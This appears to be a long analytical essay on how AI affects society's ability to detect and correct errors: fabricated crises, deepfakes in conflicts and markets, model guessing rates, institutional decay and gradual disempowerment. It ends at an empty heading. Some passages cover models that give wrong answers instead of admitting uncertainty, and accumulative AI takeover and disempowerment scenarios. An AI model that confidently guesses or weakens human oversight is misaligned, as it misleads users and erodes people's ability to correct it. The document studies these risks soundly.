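A proof checker can't show who deserves credit. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The understanding that people gain from reading a proof is the hardest part to replace. Referees and readers learn why a theorem is true, and often reuse the idea elsewhere. Even when a long machine-written proof is certain to be correct, they may learn very little from it until somebody has worked through it.

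### Which fields have such a check?

Few fields have anything as strong, though many have a partial check:

| Field | What a machine can check | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a proof follows from its definitions | Decide whether it proves the intended statement |
| Software | Whether code meets a formal specification | Decide what the code ought to do |
| References and legal citations | Whether the source exists | Judge whether it supports the claim |
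| Experiments and surveys | Whether the reported calculations add up | Repeat the work and collect new data |
| News | Whether a quotation matches a transcript | Find out what happened |

Software comes closest to mathematics because code can also be proved correct. In a March 2026 talk, de Moura described how a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a data-compression library, in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

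Much of the mathematics in theoretical physics isn't yet in a form that Lean can use. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, Lean users discussing one physics result pointed out that somebody would first have to build the background theory in Lean, which would be a lot of work.

In the social sciences, the need to collect new data limits how much AI can speed up error correction. AI could plan a replication and analyse the results in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to recruit people and wait to see what they do. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports similar replication rates across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Governments rely on these fields when they choose a school reform or a welfare policy.

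### Guessing and missing facts

When no kernel can reject wrong answers, it matters a lot whether an AI admits that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

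Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions. The first guesses on 59% of the rest and gives about 18 wrong answers, a fifth of all its answers. The second guesses on 4% and gives about one wrong answer, under 2% of its total. The second is far more useful for checking facts. The 59% and 4% rates come from a deliberately hard test, so everyday answers should be wrong less often.

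*AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an audit in which 49.6% of chatbots' answers to health questions were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic. The researchers had written the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*). The figures are therefore weak evidence of how chatbots answer the average question, but people who already believe in a false cancer cure may well ask leading questions too.

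An AI also can't supply facts that nobody has gathered. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested AI debunking conversations within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell by about seven points more than in the control groups, roughly half the effect on older theories. Reading a plain list of the known facts reduced belief significantly less than the conversations did. So little was known about Trump's attacker that the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for it.

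That was good advice, but somebody then had to investigate and publish the findings. The older theories were easier to refute because reporters, scientists and official inquiries had spent years investigating them. If answer engines take away the income that pays for such reporting, AI will have less evidence to correct people with.

### When a second check is independent

An AI checker may also share the mistakes of the AI that wrote the paper. Suppose 10% of AI-written papers contain a serious error, and a second AI checks them. If its mistakes are independent of the first AI's and it catches 80% of the errors, 2% of papers still contain one. But if half the errors come from something both models learned, and the checker misses all of those while catching 80% of the rest, 6% do. A third model with the same training would lower that only to 5.2%, and adding more such models could not bring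 it below 5%.

Developers already use related models to check each other's work. In early 2026, OpenAI used ChatGPT to help verify proofs by another of its models before submitting them to a mathematics challenge. Such a check can catch slips, but it is weaker evidence than a Lean certificate. Törnberg suggests choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgement before the reviewers see one another's.

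AI adds an independent check when it goes back to the original evidence, or when something outside the model can prove it wrong, such as a proof checker, a new measurement or an opponent with a reason to object. It must also be able to answer that it doesn't know, and somebody has to act on what it finds. When AI only summarises published work, its agreement is not further evidence that the work is correct. Using different models doesn't solve this if they all rely on the same mistaken source, such as the *Cureus* paper that mentioned the invented disease bixonimania.

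In the reservoir town, an AI could find an error in the laboratory's calculations within minutes. If the council had closed the laboratory, the AI would have only old results, and every chatbot in town might answer that the water was safe.

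## Sudden fabricated crises compared with widespread false belief

A forged notice could harm the reservoir town before anyone had tested the water, even with the town's laboratory open. Suppose a test takes six hours, and the local hospital has ten minutes to decide whether to start the morning's dialysis. The forger only has to deceive whoever makes that decision, and only for ten minutes. Such a notice is an *acute trigger*, a single fabrication that provokes a harmful decision before anyone can check it.

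*Diffuse misbelief* is a false belief that a large part of a population holds for a long time. It usually does great harm only when millions of people hold it for years, because the harm comes through how they vote, which official advice they follow and which policies they will accept.

A sudden fabricated crisis is dangerous when checking whether it is real takes longer than deciding how to respond. AI could widen that gap because convincing fakes take longer to check and automation speeds up decisions. AI also lets one person make many attempts at fabricating a crisis.

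### Minutes on the stock market

The most precisely timed case predates generative AI. At 1:07:50 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) reports that the first high-speed trading firms reacted 15 seconds later. The Dow Jones index fell more than 150 points, and KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets* cites an estimate that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. The agency announced the hack at 1:12. By about 1:13, shares, bonds and oil were back near their earlier prices, according to the Associated Press (2013).

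People disagree about whether humans were fooled or only trading programs. A security consultant told KQED that programs had picked out the alarming words and sold without human involvement. The market analyst Eric Hunsader thought people had sold first and programs had then joined in, because a program would have reacted within milliseconds. Karppi and Crawford, in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, caution that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make it hard to establish what caused what.

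The agency was as well placed as any institution could be to correct this error, since it knew it had not sent the tweet. It still took four minutes to do so, about sixteen times as long as the first fast traders took to react.

On 22 May 2023, a picture that was probably AI-generated appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. The Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge shared it with large audiences. *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2023) reports that the S&P 500 fell about 0.3% just after 10 am, then quickly recovered as news of the hoax spread. The county fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, and Kertscher, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, writes that local authorities had debunked the report within 20 minutes. A researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat had already noticed that a fence in the picture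 melted into the crowd barriers and that no witnesses were posting. A current image generator would probably get the fence right, but faking the witness posts would be harder.

The 2013 tweet had no picture but moved the market about three times as far as the Pentagon picture did. One likely reason is that the tweet came from a news agency's own account, while the picture came from a Facebook user who also posted about the QAnon conspiracy theory.

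Newsrooms can also make a sudden false report do more harm. On 7 April 2025, a false report spread that Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, a CNBC employee wrongly believed that the newsroom had confirmed the report and put it on screen by 10:18 am. Reuters repeated it two minutes later, citing CNBC, so traders who looked for a second source would not have found independent confirmation there. The White House's denial reached CNBC's viewers at 10:33, according to PolitiFact.

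In all three cases, prices recovered or fell back within the hour. People who traded at the wrong moment lost money to the people on the other side of their trades, but the economy as a whole lost very little.

### Stopping the trains

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, someone circulated a picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the track, could not tell in time whether the picture was real, so it stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The stoppage delayed 32 services (1News (2025)).

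Here too, checking took much longer than deciding, but Network Rail could stop the trains while it checked. That was easy to reverse and would do little harm if the bridge was sound, whereas running trains over a damaged bridge could have killed people. An institution with such an option can be fooled without serious harm. But a hoaxer could exploit this caution to stop trains every week, and staff who had inspected fifty sound bridges might be slow to inspect the next one.

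### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In wartime there may be no harmless way to pause. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan. The two nuclear-armed countries then fought for about four days.

On 8 May a video spread that appeared to show a Pakistani general, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. The *Times of India*, *The Statesman* and other outlets reported the admission as fact. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a press conference from the previous December and found that the voice was probably AI-generated. An account that analyses public military footage had flagged the video on the day it spread (Express Tribune, 2025, *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*). The Indian fact-checkers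 at BOOM debunked it at 1:15 pm the next day (Chatterjee, 2025, *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*). The outlets rewrote or removed their stories. The deception therefore lasted between a few hours and about a day, a large part of a four-day conflict.

Other errors did not require AI. Just before midnight on 8 May, a journalist at a Hindi-language network messaged colleagues that the Indian navy might attack soon, and a colleague replied "Karachi". Within minutes the channel was reporting that the navy had struck Karachi's port, according to Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan*. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) found that several outlets illustrated the story with a picture of a 2023 naval drill, and that an Indian cabinet minister shared the picture. Pakistan's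 deputy prime minister cited a fake front page of the *Daily Telegraph* when praising his country's air force in the Senate on 15 May (Alt News).

Khan and colleagues found that only 73 (17%) of the 437 misleading X posts they examined carried a Community Note. An AI-generated image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi drew 9.6 million views without one. But only 13 of the 101 fact-checks BOOM (2025) published that month involved AI, while nearly two-thirds dealt with old or unrelated material.

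The fabrications fooled editors, a minister and a deputy prime minister, all of whom had staff who could have checked. Khan and colleagues say that disinformation contributed to the escalation, but they do not identify a military decision that either side based on a fake. The fighting stopped on 10 May, when the two armies' heads of operations spoke by telephone, using a channel that both sides trusted and that did not depend on television or X.

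### When the fake comes from inside

The wars of 2026 produced far more AI material. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) describes fabricated satellite images and invented official statements in the conflict between the United States and Iran, often with millions of views. Manara Magazine (2026) reports that observers also dismissed real video of Iranian missile strikes on Tel Aviv as AI-generated, and that AI tools for checking footage wrongly labelled some real videos as fake. These tools speed up checking, but such errors make their results unsafe to rely on.

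For military decisions, the most worrying case comes from Russia. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) describes AI-generated videos, apparently propaganda for outsiders, that claim territory Russian troops have not taken. In early December 2026, Russia's command also reportedly dismissed a regiment's commander for passing off AI-altered videos as evidence of advances that never happened (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains*). If this report is right, his superiors received the fakes through the army's own chain of command, which gave them more reason to believe the videos than anything on social media. A general who thought the regiment held a village might send other troops through it.

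### Could a deepfake start a nuclear war?

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. A government that wants to launch its own missiles before they are destroyed must detect the attack, confirm it, brief the leader and send the order within that time. That might leave the leader ten minutes to decide. Between India and Pakistan, the whole flight could take less than ten minutes.

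A fake video cannot produce a missile warning by itself. In the American system, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and ground radars detect the missiles, and officers want both to show an attack before they treat it as real. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

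Petrov's judgement depended on what he believed about the world outside his bunker. The analyst Erin Dumbacher argued in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2025 that the danger comes from deepfakes combined with automated warning systems, according to Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*. A fake could change how an officer reads an alarm without interfering with any sensor. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way, and that an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. An alarm should then raise the officer's estimate to about 9%. If a convincing video of an enemy leader announcing a strike had already raised the estimate to 1 in 100, the same alarm should raise it to about 91%.

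A second, independent sensor can greatly lower this estimate. If the radars then detect nothing, and that result is 1,000 times as likely when there is no attack, the estimate drops from 91% to about 1%. But a radar cannot detect a distant missile until it has climbed above the horizon, so detecting nothing is weak evidence for the first several minutes. Waiting is safer than it seems for a country with missile submarines at sea, because it could still retaliate after an attack. Countries without them have a stronger reason to decide early.

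Published analyses have mostly focused on the deception of leaders and their advisers rather than of sensors. *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a 2020 book edited by Harold Trinkunas, Herbert Lin and Benjamin Loehrke, considered how social media could worsen a nuclear crisis. Lin's later *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* notes that language models can produce misleading material in enormous quantities. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes Lin's conclusion that AI could overload analysts and shorten the time for decisions. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports that an American special operations leader gave the warning in the title.

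Lin's three scenarios are hypothetical, but fakes have fooled or nearly fooled real leaders. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear weapons, and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered that the story was fictitious. In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso made an AI video of a military coup in France, which drew over 12 million views (News Central's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video*). An African head of state took it seriously enough to write to Emmanuel Macron, "I am very worried" (Heise's *Fake news about coup*). In both cases the damage went no further than messages between governments.

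Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning and surveillance could instead give leaders longer to decide. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) similarly suggests that autonomous systems might reassure leaders by showing them that an adversary's forces were not preparing a surprise attack. It also warns that faster conventional fighting could push a losing side towards nuclear weapons sooner. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

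### Rumours about banks

A bank run is unusual because a false rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail. Suppose a sound bank owes its depositors £100 million and holds £20 million in cash and £90 million in loans, which it can sell quickly for only 70% of their value. If depositors withdraw £20 million, it pays them in cash. If they withdraw £50 million, it has to sell about £43 million of loans to raise the rest. It then has £47 million of loans left and still owes £50 million, so it is insolvent, and a denial that evening would be too late.

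Online banking has shortened the time available to respond to a bank run. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on 9 March 2023. The bank's losses were real, so the case shows how fast a run can happen, but not that a lie can cause one. Most of its deposits were also above the deposit insurance limit. Most ordinary savers are fully insured, so they have no reason to join a run, whatever they have heard.

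During the fighting in May 2025, a false rumour on WhatsApp warned of a huge cyberattack on Indian banks. BOOM reported that some shopkeepers refused digital payments and that queues at cash machines were unusually long. Nothing suggests that AI wrote the message or that a bank came close to failing. AI could make such a rumour more convincing with forged screenshots of failed withdrawals or a cloned voice of a bank's chief executive, but for a run to bring down the bank, depositors would still have to withdraw enough uninsured money before the central bank could lend against its loans.

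### Comparing the two paths

| | Acute trigger | Diffuse misbelief |
|---|---|---|
| People deceived | One leader, a few editors or the fastest traders | Millions |
| Time to correct | Minutes to days | Years |
| What correction can undo | Prices and train timetables, but not a missile launch | Votes and policies, slowly, but not deaths |
| Worst outcome | Nuclear war | Many deaths from disease or bad policy, spread over years |

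At worst, a sudden fabricated crisis could do more harm than widespread false belief, but only if several safeguards failed together, and no fabrication is known to have caused anything close to that much harm. Widespread false belief has already caused deaths, as in Samoa, but it develops slowly, which gives institutions more chances to respond.

AI could matter most by increasing the number of attempts to fabricate a crisis. If safeguards stop 99.9% of dangerous fabrications and one appears each decade, the chance that one gets through in that time is 0.1%. With 50 a decade, it is about 5%. These figures are invented, and the 5% holds only if attempts are independent. More attempts might also make officials better at spotting fakes, or wear them out with false alarms.

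Even an institution that knows the truth may be too slow to pass it on. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming missile. Officials knew within about three minutes that there was no missile, but they took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, longer than a real missile would have taken to arrive.

Weak institutions make the dangerous interval even longer. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iranian officials and state media repeated a false claim for weeks. State television withdrew it on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation", according to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. A government that hears only from broadcasters like these cannot quickly check a fabrication. The fake may then survive long enough to affect ordinary politics, and a sudden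 crisis can leave widespread false belief behind. iVerify Pakistan found that doctored videos of generals admitting to jet losses in May 2025 were still circulating months later.

### Detecting each kind of damage

Detecting an acute trigger requires *rapid authentication*, a quick way to establish who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. A government could sign its statements cryptographically so that software could reject a forgery in seconds, or an official could call back on a number agreed in advance. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) proposes a hotline on which India and Pakistan could report suspected deepfakes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* warns that deepfakes could also compromise crisis channels, so the hotline would itself need protection. It also warns that a government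 might refuse to answer. Drills could measure how many minutes a denial takes to reach the decision-maker.

Authentication establishes where a message came from, so it does not help when the real sender is wrong. On 10 March 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted that the navy had escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, but it had not. The price of American crude oil fell by as much as 19%, and the post disappeared after about ten minutes (Fortune, 2026). Any signature check would have passed the post, so catching the error required asking the navy.

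Tracking widespread false belief calls for surveys that ask comparable samples the same questions every year, with the precautions against guessing and partisan answers described earlier. A yearly survey would have missed the 2013 tweet, because the false belief appeared and faded within five minutes. Authentication would not help against the vaccine headline in the *Chicago Tribune*, because the *Tribune* really did publish it.

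## Whether institutional decay could become catastrophic and permanent

Hawaii's officials corrected their false missile warning after 38 minutes. Institutions could decay until nobody corrects such errors. Some researchers fear that this could end in a global disaster, or in a society that never regains its ability to find out when it is wrong.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but people can eventually recover, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Its examples of catastrophes include the Black Death and the failure of democratic institutions under AI disinformation, which might kill hardly anyone. The argument is easier to test with a stricter definition, in which a *catastrophe* kills or ruins at least a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. Permanence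 is a separate matter, since the Black Death was catastrophic but temporary, while a society with slightly worse medicine forever would suffer permanent harm far short of catastrophe.

### Causing a disaster or failing to stop one

Institutional decay could cause a disaster directly. For example, a drug regulator that had stopped checking its evidence might approve a poisonous drug. But most regulators cover one country, and doctors elsewhere would probably notice the deaths. An error of this kind probably couldn't ruin 800 million people unless many countries made it at the same time.

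The more plausible claim is that decay would leave societies less able to handle a disaster with some other cause. As an invented example, suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a new disease that could kill hundreds of millions, and that working laboratories, health agencies and news organisations contain 95% of such outbreaks. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.1% a year, or about 5% over fifty years. If decay cut the share contained to 70%, the chance would rise to 0.6% a year, or about 26% over fifty years.

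The risk can also grow even if institutions do not decay. Seger argued in 2023 that epistemic security deserves priority as a global catastrophic risk, even if its present state is not especially dire and the threats to it do not get much worse, because the level of it that a society needs is rising. In the example, if the yearly chance of a dangerous outbreak rose from 2% to 12%, institutions that still contained 95% of outbreaks would face the same 0.6% risk as the decayed ones. They would have to contain just over 99% to bring the risk back to 0.1%.

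This argument needs evidence that threats have outgrown the ability to deal with them, and nobody has measured either well enough to compare them. Surveys of trust and counts of errors can't easily refute it, because it doesn't depend on evidence of decline. Seger herself wrote in International Security Journal that good information is easier to produce and share than ever. COVID-19 fits both halves of her argument, because scientists had a vaccine within a year and many people then refused it.

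The 2024 riots in England are a small-scale example of the second claim. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) reports that officials were slow to release information about a violent attack in Southport, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime. Rioters then targeted Muslims and migrants. The false stories turned one crime into unrest across the country.

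Seger also describes workshops in which 30 experts imagined four larger crises, including a run on British banks and a legal system that could no longer verify its own records. Lies about the banks set off the run, and in another scenario lies spread after a chemical attack and turned people against a minority falsely blamed for it. Such exercises are good for finding weak points but provide little evidence of how likely the crises are, because the experts were asked to imagine things going wrong. Seger reports that earlier exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19, but a fair test would also count the imagined failures that never happened.

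AI may be one of the dangers that weak institutions fail to handle. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that safety rules need a working regulator to define "safe" and enforce them. They imagine an agency that invites public comments and receives a million, all polite, relevant and within the rules. No single comment does any harm, but the staff can no longer read them all or tell which ones reflect real concern.

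### How small failures might add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the familiar scenario of a sudden AI takeover with an *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the paper's illustration, set in 2040, fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, people no longer trust official sources, surveillance is everywhere and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of jobs. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people believe the worst about one another, and governments that might have cooperated go to war.

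Damage to knowledge is only one part of this story. It doesn't cause the blackout, but it stops people from organising a recovery. The story shows that these events could combine, but includes no estimate of how likely that is. Without the cyberattack or the unemployment, the result may be a badly informed society that still functions.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. But connections also spread remedies. Researchers in one country published the virus's genome, and laboratories elsewhere were designing vaccines from it within days.

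Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a different reason why decay might be hard to reverse. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Citizens have formal controls such as voting, but a government also relies on them to pay taxes and do its work, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of that work, people could gradually lose this influence without anyone seizing power, which the paper calls *gradual disempowerment*.

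The argument is mainly about economies, cultures and states, but it also applies to institutions that correct errors. A statistician can refuse to publish a false figure, or give the true one to a newspaper. If an AI system produced the figures and followed every instruction from the ministry, nobody in the office would be able to refuse. A designer could build a system that refused to produce false figures, but the ministry would have to be willing to use it.

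Yang and colleagues add that the damage may weaken people's ability to deal with it. They expect persuasion by AI, reliance on AI for thinking, and feedback between people and machines to amplify one another, and they urge action before institutions lose the resilience needed to respond. If a bridge inspectorate decays, for example, cracks go unreported and unrepaired. *AI for epistemics* makes the general point that people with worse information and tools for reasoning find it harder to improve them. It gives the example of cults that cut members off from doubting relatives, and cites the Scientific Revolution as a case where better information and tools made further improvement easier.

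### A model in which recovery stops

The simple model of false belief can include this feedback. In the earlier version, believers gave up a false belief at the same rate however many of them there were. Suppose instead that the people who don't hold the belief do all the correcting. If *F* is the share who believe it, the correction rate becomes *c*(1 − *F*), and *F* changes at the rate

*m*(1 − *F*) − *c*(1 − *F*)*F* = (1 − *F*)(*m* − *cF*)

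The long-run share of believers is now *m*/*c*, and if the share moves slightly away from that level, the gap shrinks at the rate *c* − *m*. With *m* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.20, 10% of the society believes the falsehood at the start and 18% of believers give it up each year (0.20 × 0.9), as in the earlier version. The table compares the two versions as correction weakens.

| Strength of correction | Long-run share, no feedback | Half-life of a small shock | Long-run share, with feedback | Half-life of a small shock |
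|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (*c* = 0.18 or 0.20) | 10% | 3.5 years | 10% | 3.9 years |
| A quarter (*c* = 0.045 or 0.05) | 31% | 11 years | 40% | 23 years |
| A tenth (*c* = 0.018 or 0.02) | 53% | 18 years | 100% | No recovery |

Weak correction does harm in both versions, but only the version with feedback has a point at which recovery stops, which is when *c* falls to *m*. At that point, even when nearly everybody believes the falsehood, the few who don't cannot win people back faster than they lose them.

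The model also makes Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulation precise. Suppose that every ten years a scare adds five percentage points to the share of believers, and that no single scare is a disaster. With *c* at 0.20, most of the damage fades before the next scare, and the share never rises much above 16%. In the weaker society, with *c* at 0.05, the share starts at 40% and reaches about 63% at the tenth scare. It then keeps rising, because the society recovers less than five points each decade.

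Even so, the damage in this model isn't permanent. If 99% of people believed the falsehood and somebody restored *c* to 0.20, the share would fall to 50% in about 26 years, because the remaining 1% would convince others, who would convince more.

A permanent trap requires stronger feedback. Suppose each correction needs two people who reject the falsehood, one to find the error and another with the authority to act on it. The correction rate is then *c*(1 − *F*)². With *c* at about 0.22, the long-run share is again 10%, but if the share ever passes 90%, the falsehood spreads to everyone. As *c* falls, the 10% and 90% levels move towards each other, and they meet at 50% when *c* reaches 0.08. Below that, everyone eventually believes the falsehood, and once the share has passed 90%, restoring *c* to 0.22 would not prevent this.

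### Does correction depend on the people who need it?

Both versions with feedback assume that all correction comes from inside the population and weakens as belief spreads. Adding a little correction from outside changes the result. In the worst row of the table, where *c* is 0.02, the long-run share is 50% instead of 100% if something unaffected by local opinion, such as foreign scientists or a bridge collapse, leads another 1% of believers to change their minds each year. A small shock then again fades by half in about 23 years.

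Samoa's response to its measles outbreak is evidence against the assumption that correction depends on how many people already hold the right belief. Few parents there trusted the measles vaccine, yet after the outbreak began, the authorities vaccinated nearly everyone eligible, with help from foreign medical teams. The officials and doctors in charge did not share the parents' fears.

The assumption fits better if *F* describes the people who control an institution rather than the public. Lysenko needed only Stalin's support, not the public's, to stop correction inside Soviet biology. But geneticists abroad kept working. By the time Lysenko lost power, they had discovered the structure of DNA and deciphered much of the genetic code, and Soviet biologists could learn from them.

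So there is some evidence for the feedback, but much less for the complete absence of outside help that the threshold requires. In the model of knowledge collapse, the threshold instead arises because people cut their effort steeply when AI gives them good advice, but nobody has measured that effect either. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of her thresholds to later research, and Kulveit and colleagues treat tipping points as an open question. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes the evidence on gradual scenarios as limited. In its experiments, people who had used AI did worse without it. That shows a loss of skill in individuals, but not whether journals or courts would decay as a result.

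So no measured trend shows a society approaching a point of no return. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the first model with feedback, the long-run share rises smoothly as *c* falls, without a sudden jump that could serve as a warning.

### How institutions have recovered

Argentina's official statistics are a good test of whether institutional decay is permanent, because the government deliberately damaged them and outsiders could observe the results. In 2007 the government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index. By 2012 the index showed inflation of about 11%, while private economists estimated about 25%. The government fined some of those economists, so opposition members of Congress, whom it could not easily punish, published the average of their estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013. A new government took office in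 December 2015 and launched a new index in 2016, and the Fund lifted its censure.

Staff objected and lost, much as Kulveit and colleagues might expect. But the government controlled only one of several sources, so people still knew roughly what the true figure was from competing estimates. Voters could also replace the government. The recovery was still incomplete, since the statistics office warned people to treat its figures for 2007 to 2015 with caution.

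Failure can also prompt reform. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in the late 1950s, caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies. In 1962 the United States began requiring drug companies to prove that their products worked, and Britain soon set up a committee to review the safety of new drugs. These reforms depended on doctors in Germany and Australia noticing the pattern and finding somebody to publish it. If an institution has decayed so far that nobody connects a drug with the harm it causes, there is no scandal to prompt reform.

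Recovery from propaganda can take much longer. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2015 that, half a century after the war, Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still far more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. The country changed largely because new generations learned different views after foreign armies had defeated the regime, so this recovery, too, depended on outsiders.

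In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group leave out resistance to AI. In their scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people watch passively as their influence disappears. Disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance before, from the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 for limits on AI. Jedlička expects resistance to change the course of AI in some countries and fail in others.

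This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but resistance does not necessarily repair an institution. The Luddites resisted and lost. The writers were defending their own jobs, and few people have as direct an interest in a good statistics office. An angry movement might also attack experts along with technology companies. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since the reassuring examples all come from societies that recovered, and past recoveries may be a poor guide to a world with machines more capable than people.

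### Lock-in through shared AI systems

In the recoveries above, somebody outside the damaged institution still knew the truth. Permanent decay becomes more plausible if AI removes that outside source. If five institutions all used the same AI model to check claims, they could all miss the same errors, like the voters who copied one chatbot. The institutions would then compete with each other much less than they appeared to.

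Early choices about AI might also last. Jedlička compares them with railway gauges. An Act of Parliament settled Britain's standard in 1846, and once companies had laid thousands of miles of track, changing it became very expensive. Decisions about a model's training data and rules could pass to its successors in the same way. But people can undo such choices. In 1886 railways across the American South, which had used a wider gauge than most of the North, moved a rail on some 11,000 miles of track in about two days. They did so because trains from the North could not run on their lines, which was an obvious problem. An error that every model shared might not cause such an obvious problem.

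Competition between AI systems would help only if people moved to the more accurate ones. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes a possible future in which people defer more and more to their preferred AI, and each group's trust in its own system reinforces itself. Several systems survive, but nobody changes their mind because of what another group's system has found. This would require users to judge an AI's reliability mainly by asking it, which is less likely where they can check its answers against something else, such as a proof, a harvest or a bank balance.

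Differences between countries also make a single worldwide lock-in less likely. Jedlička notes that the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI in different ways, and that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions. Models from these places will therefore have different blind spots, and researchers in one place can find mistakes that another's systems miss. This helps people less if their government blocks foreign models and news, and their institutions could stay broken for as long as that government lasts.

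Even a country free to abandon a faulty AI system would need people who could do the work without it. A court could go back to human clerks within a few years if older lawyers still knew how to research a case unaided. If nobody had done so for forty years, the judges would first have to work out how to train new clerks, probably using the AI system they wanted to replace.

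## How to detect decay in institutions before they fail

People in the reservoir town would give a pollster the same answers before and after the laboratory closed. Pollsters also cannot count the people who hold a false belief until somebody has established that it is false. If a country's laboratories and reporters stopped finding errors, pollsters would have fewer known falsehoods to ask about, and the public might appear better informed every year.

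A useful leading indicator has to change before the institution fails, and it has to measure how well the institution finds and corrects errors rather than its reputation. It should also be hard to improve without doing the work better. The number of water samples the town's laboratory tests each month would do well on the first two criteria, since it would drop as soon as staff left. But a technician with a monthly target could meet it by filling a hundred bottles from the same tap. Törnberg warns that when institutions reward the activity they can measure, people neglect contributions that are harder to see.

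Trust surveys measure an institution's reputation, and their scores make a bad target. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, philanthropists and technology companies funded programmes to rebuild trust in news after the 2016 American election, and many newsrooms made this a central project. Trust mostly kept falling. Emily Bell argues there that people base trust more readily on a person's credibility than on an institution's abilities. If so, a broadcaster could raise its score by moving money from fact-checking to hiring a likeable presenter.

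### Counting people

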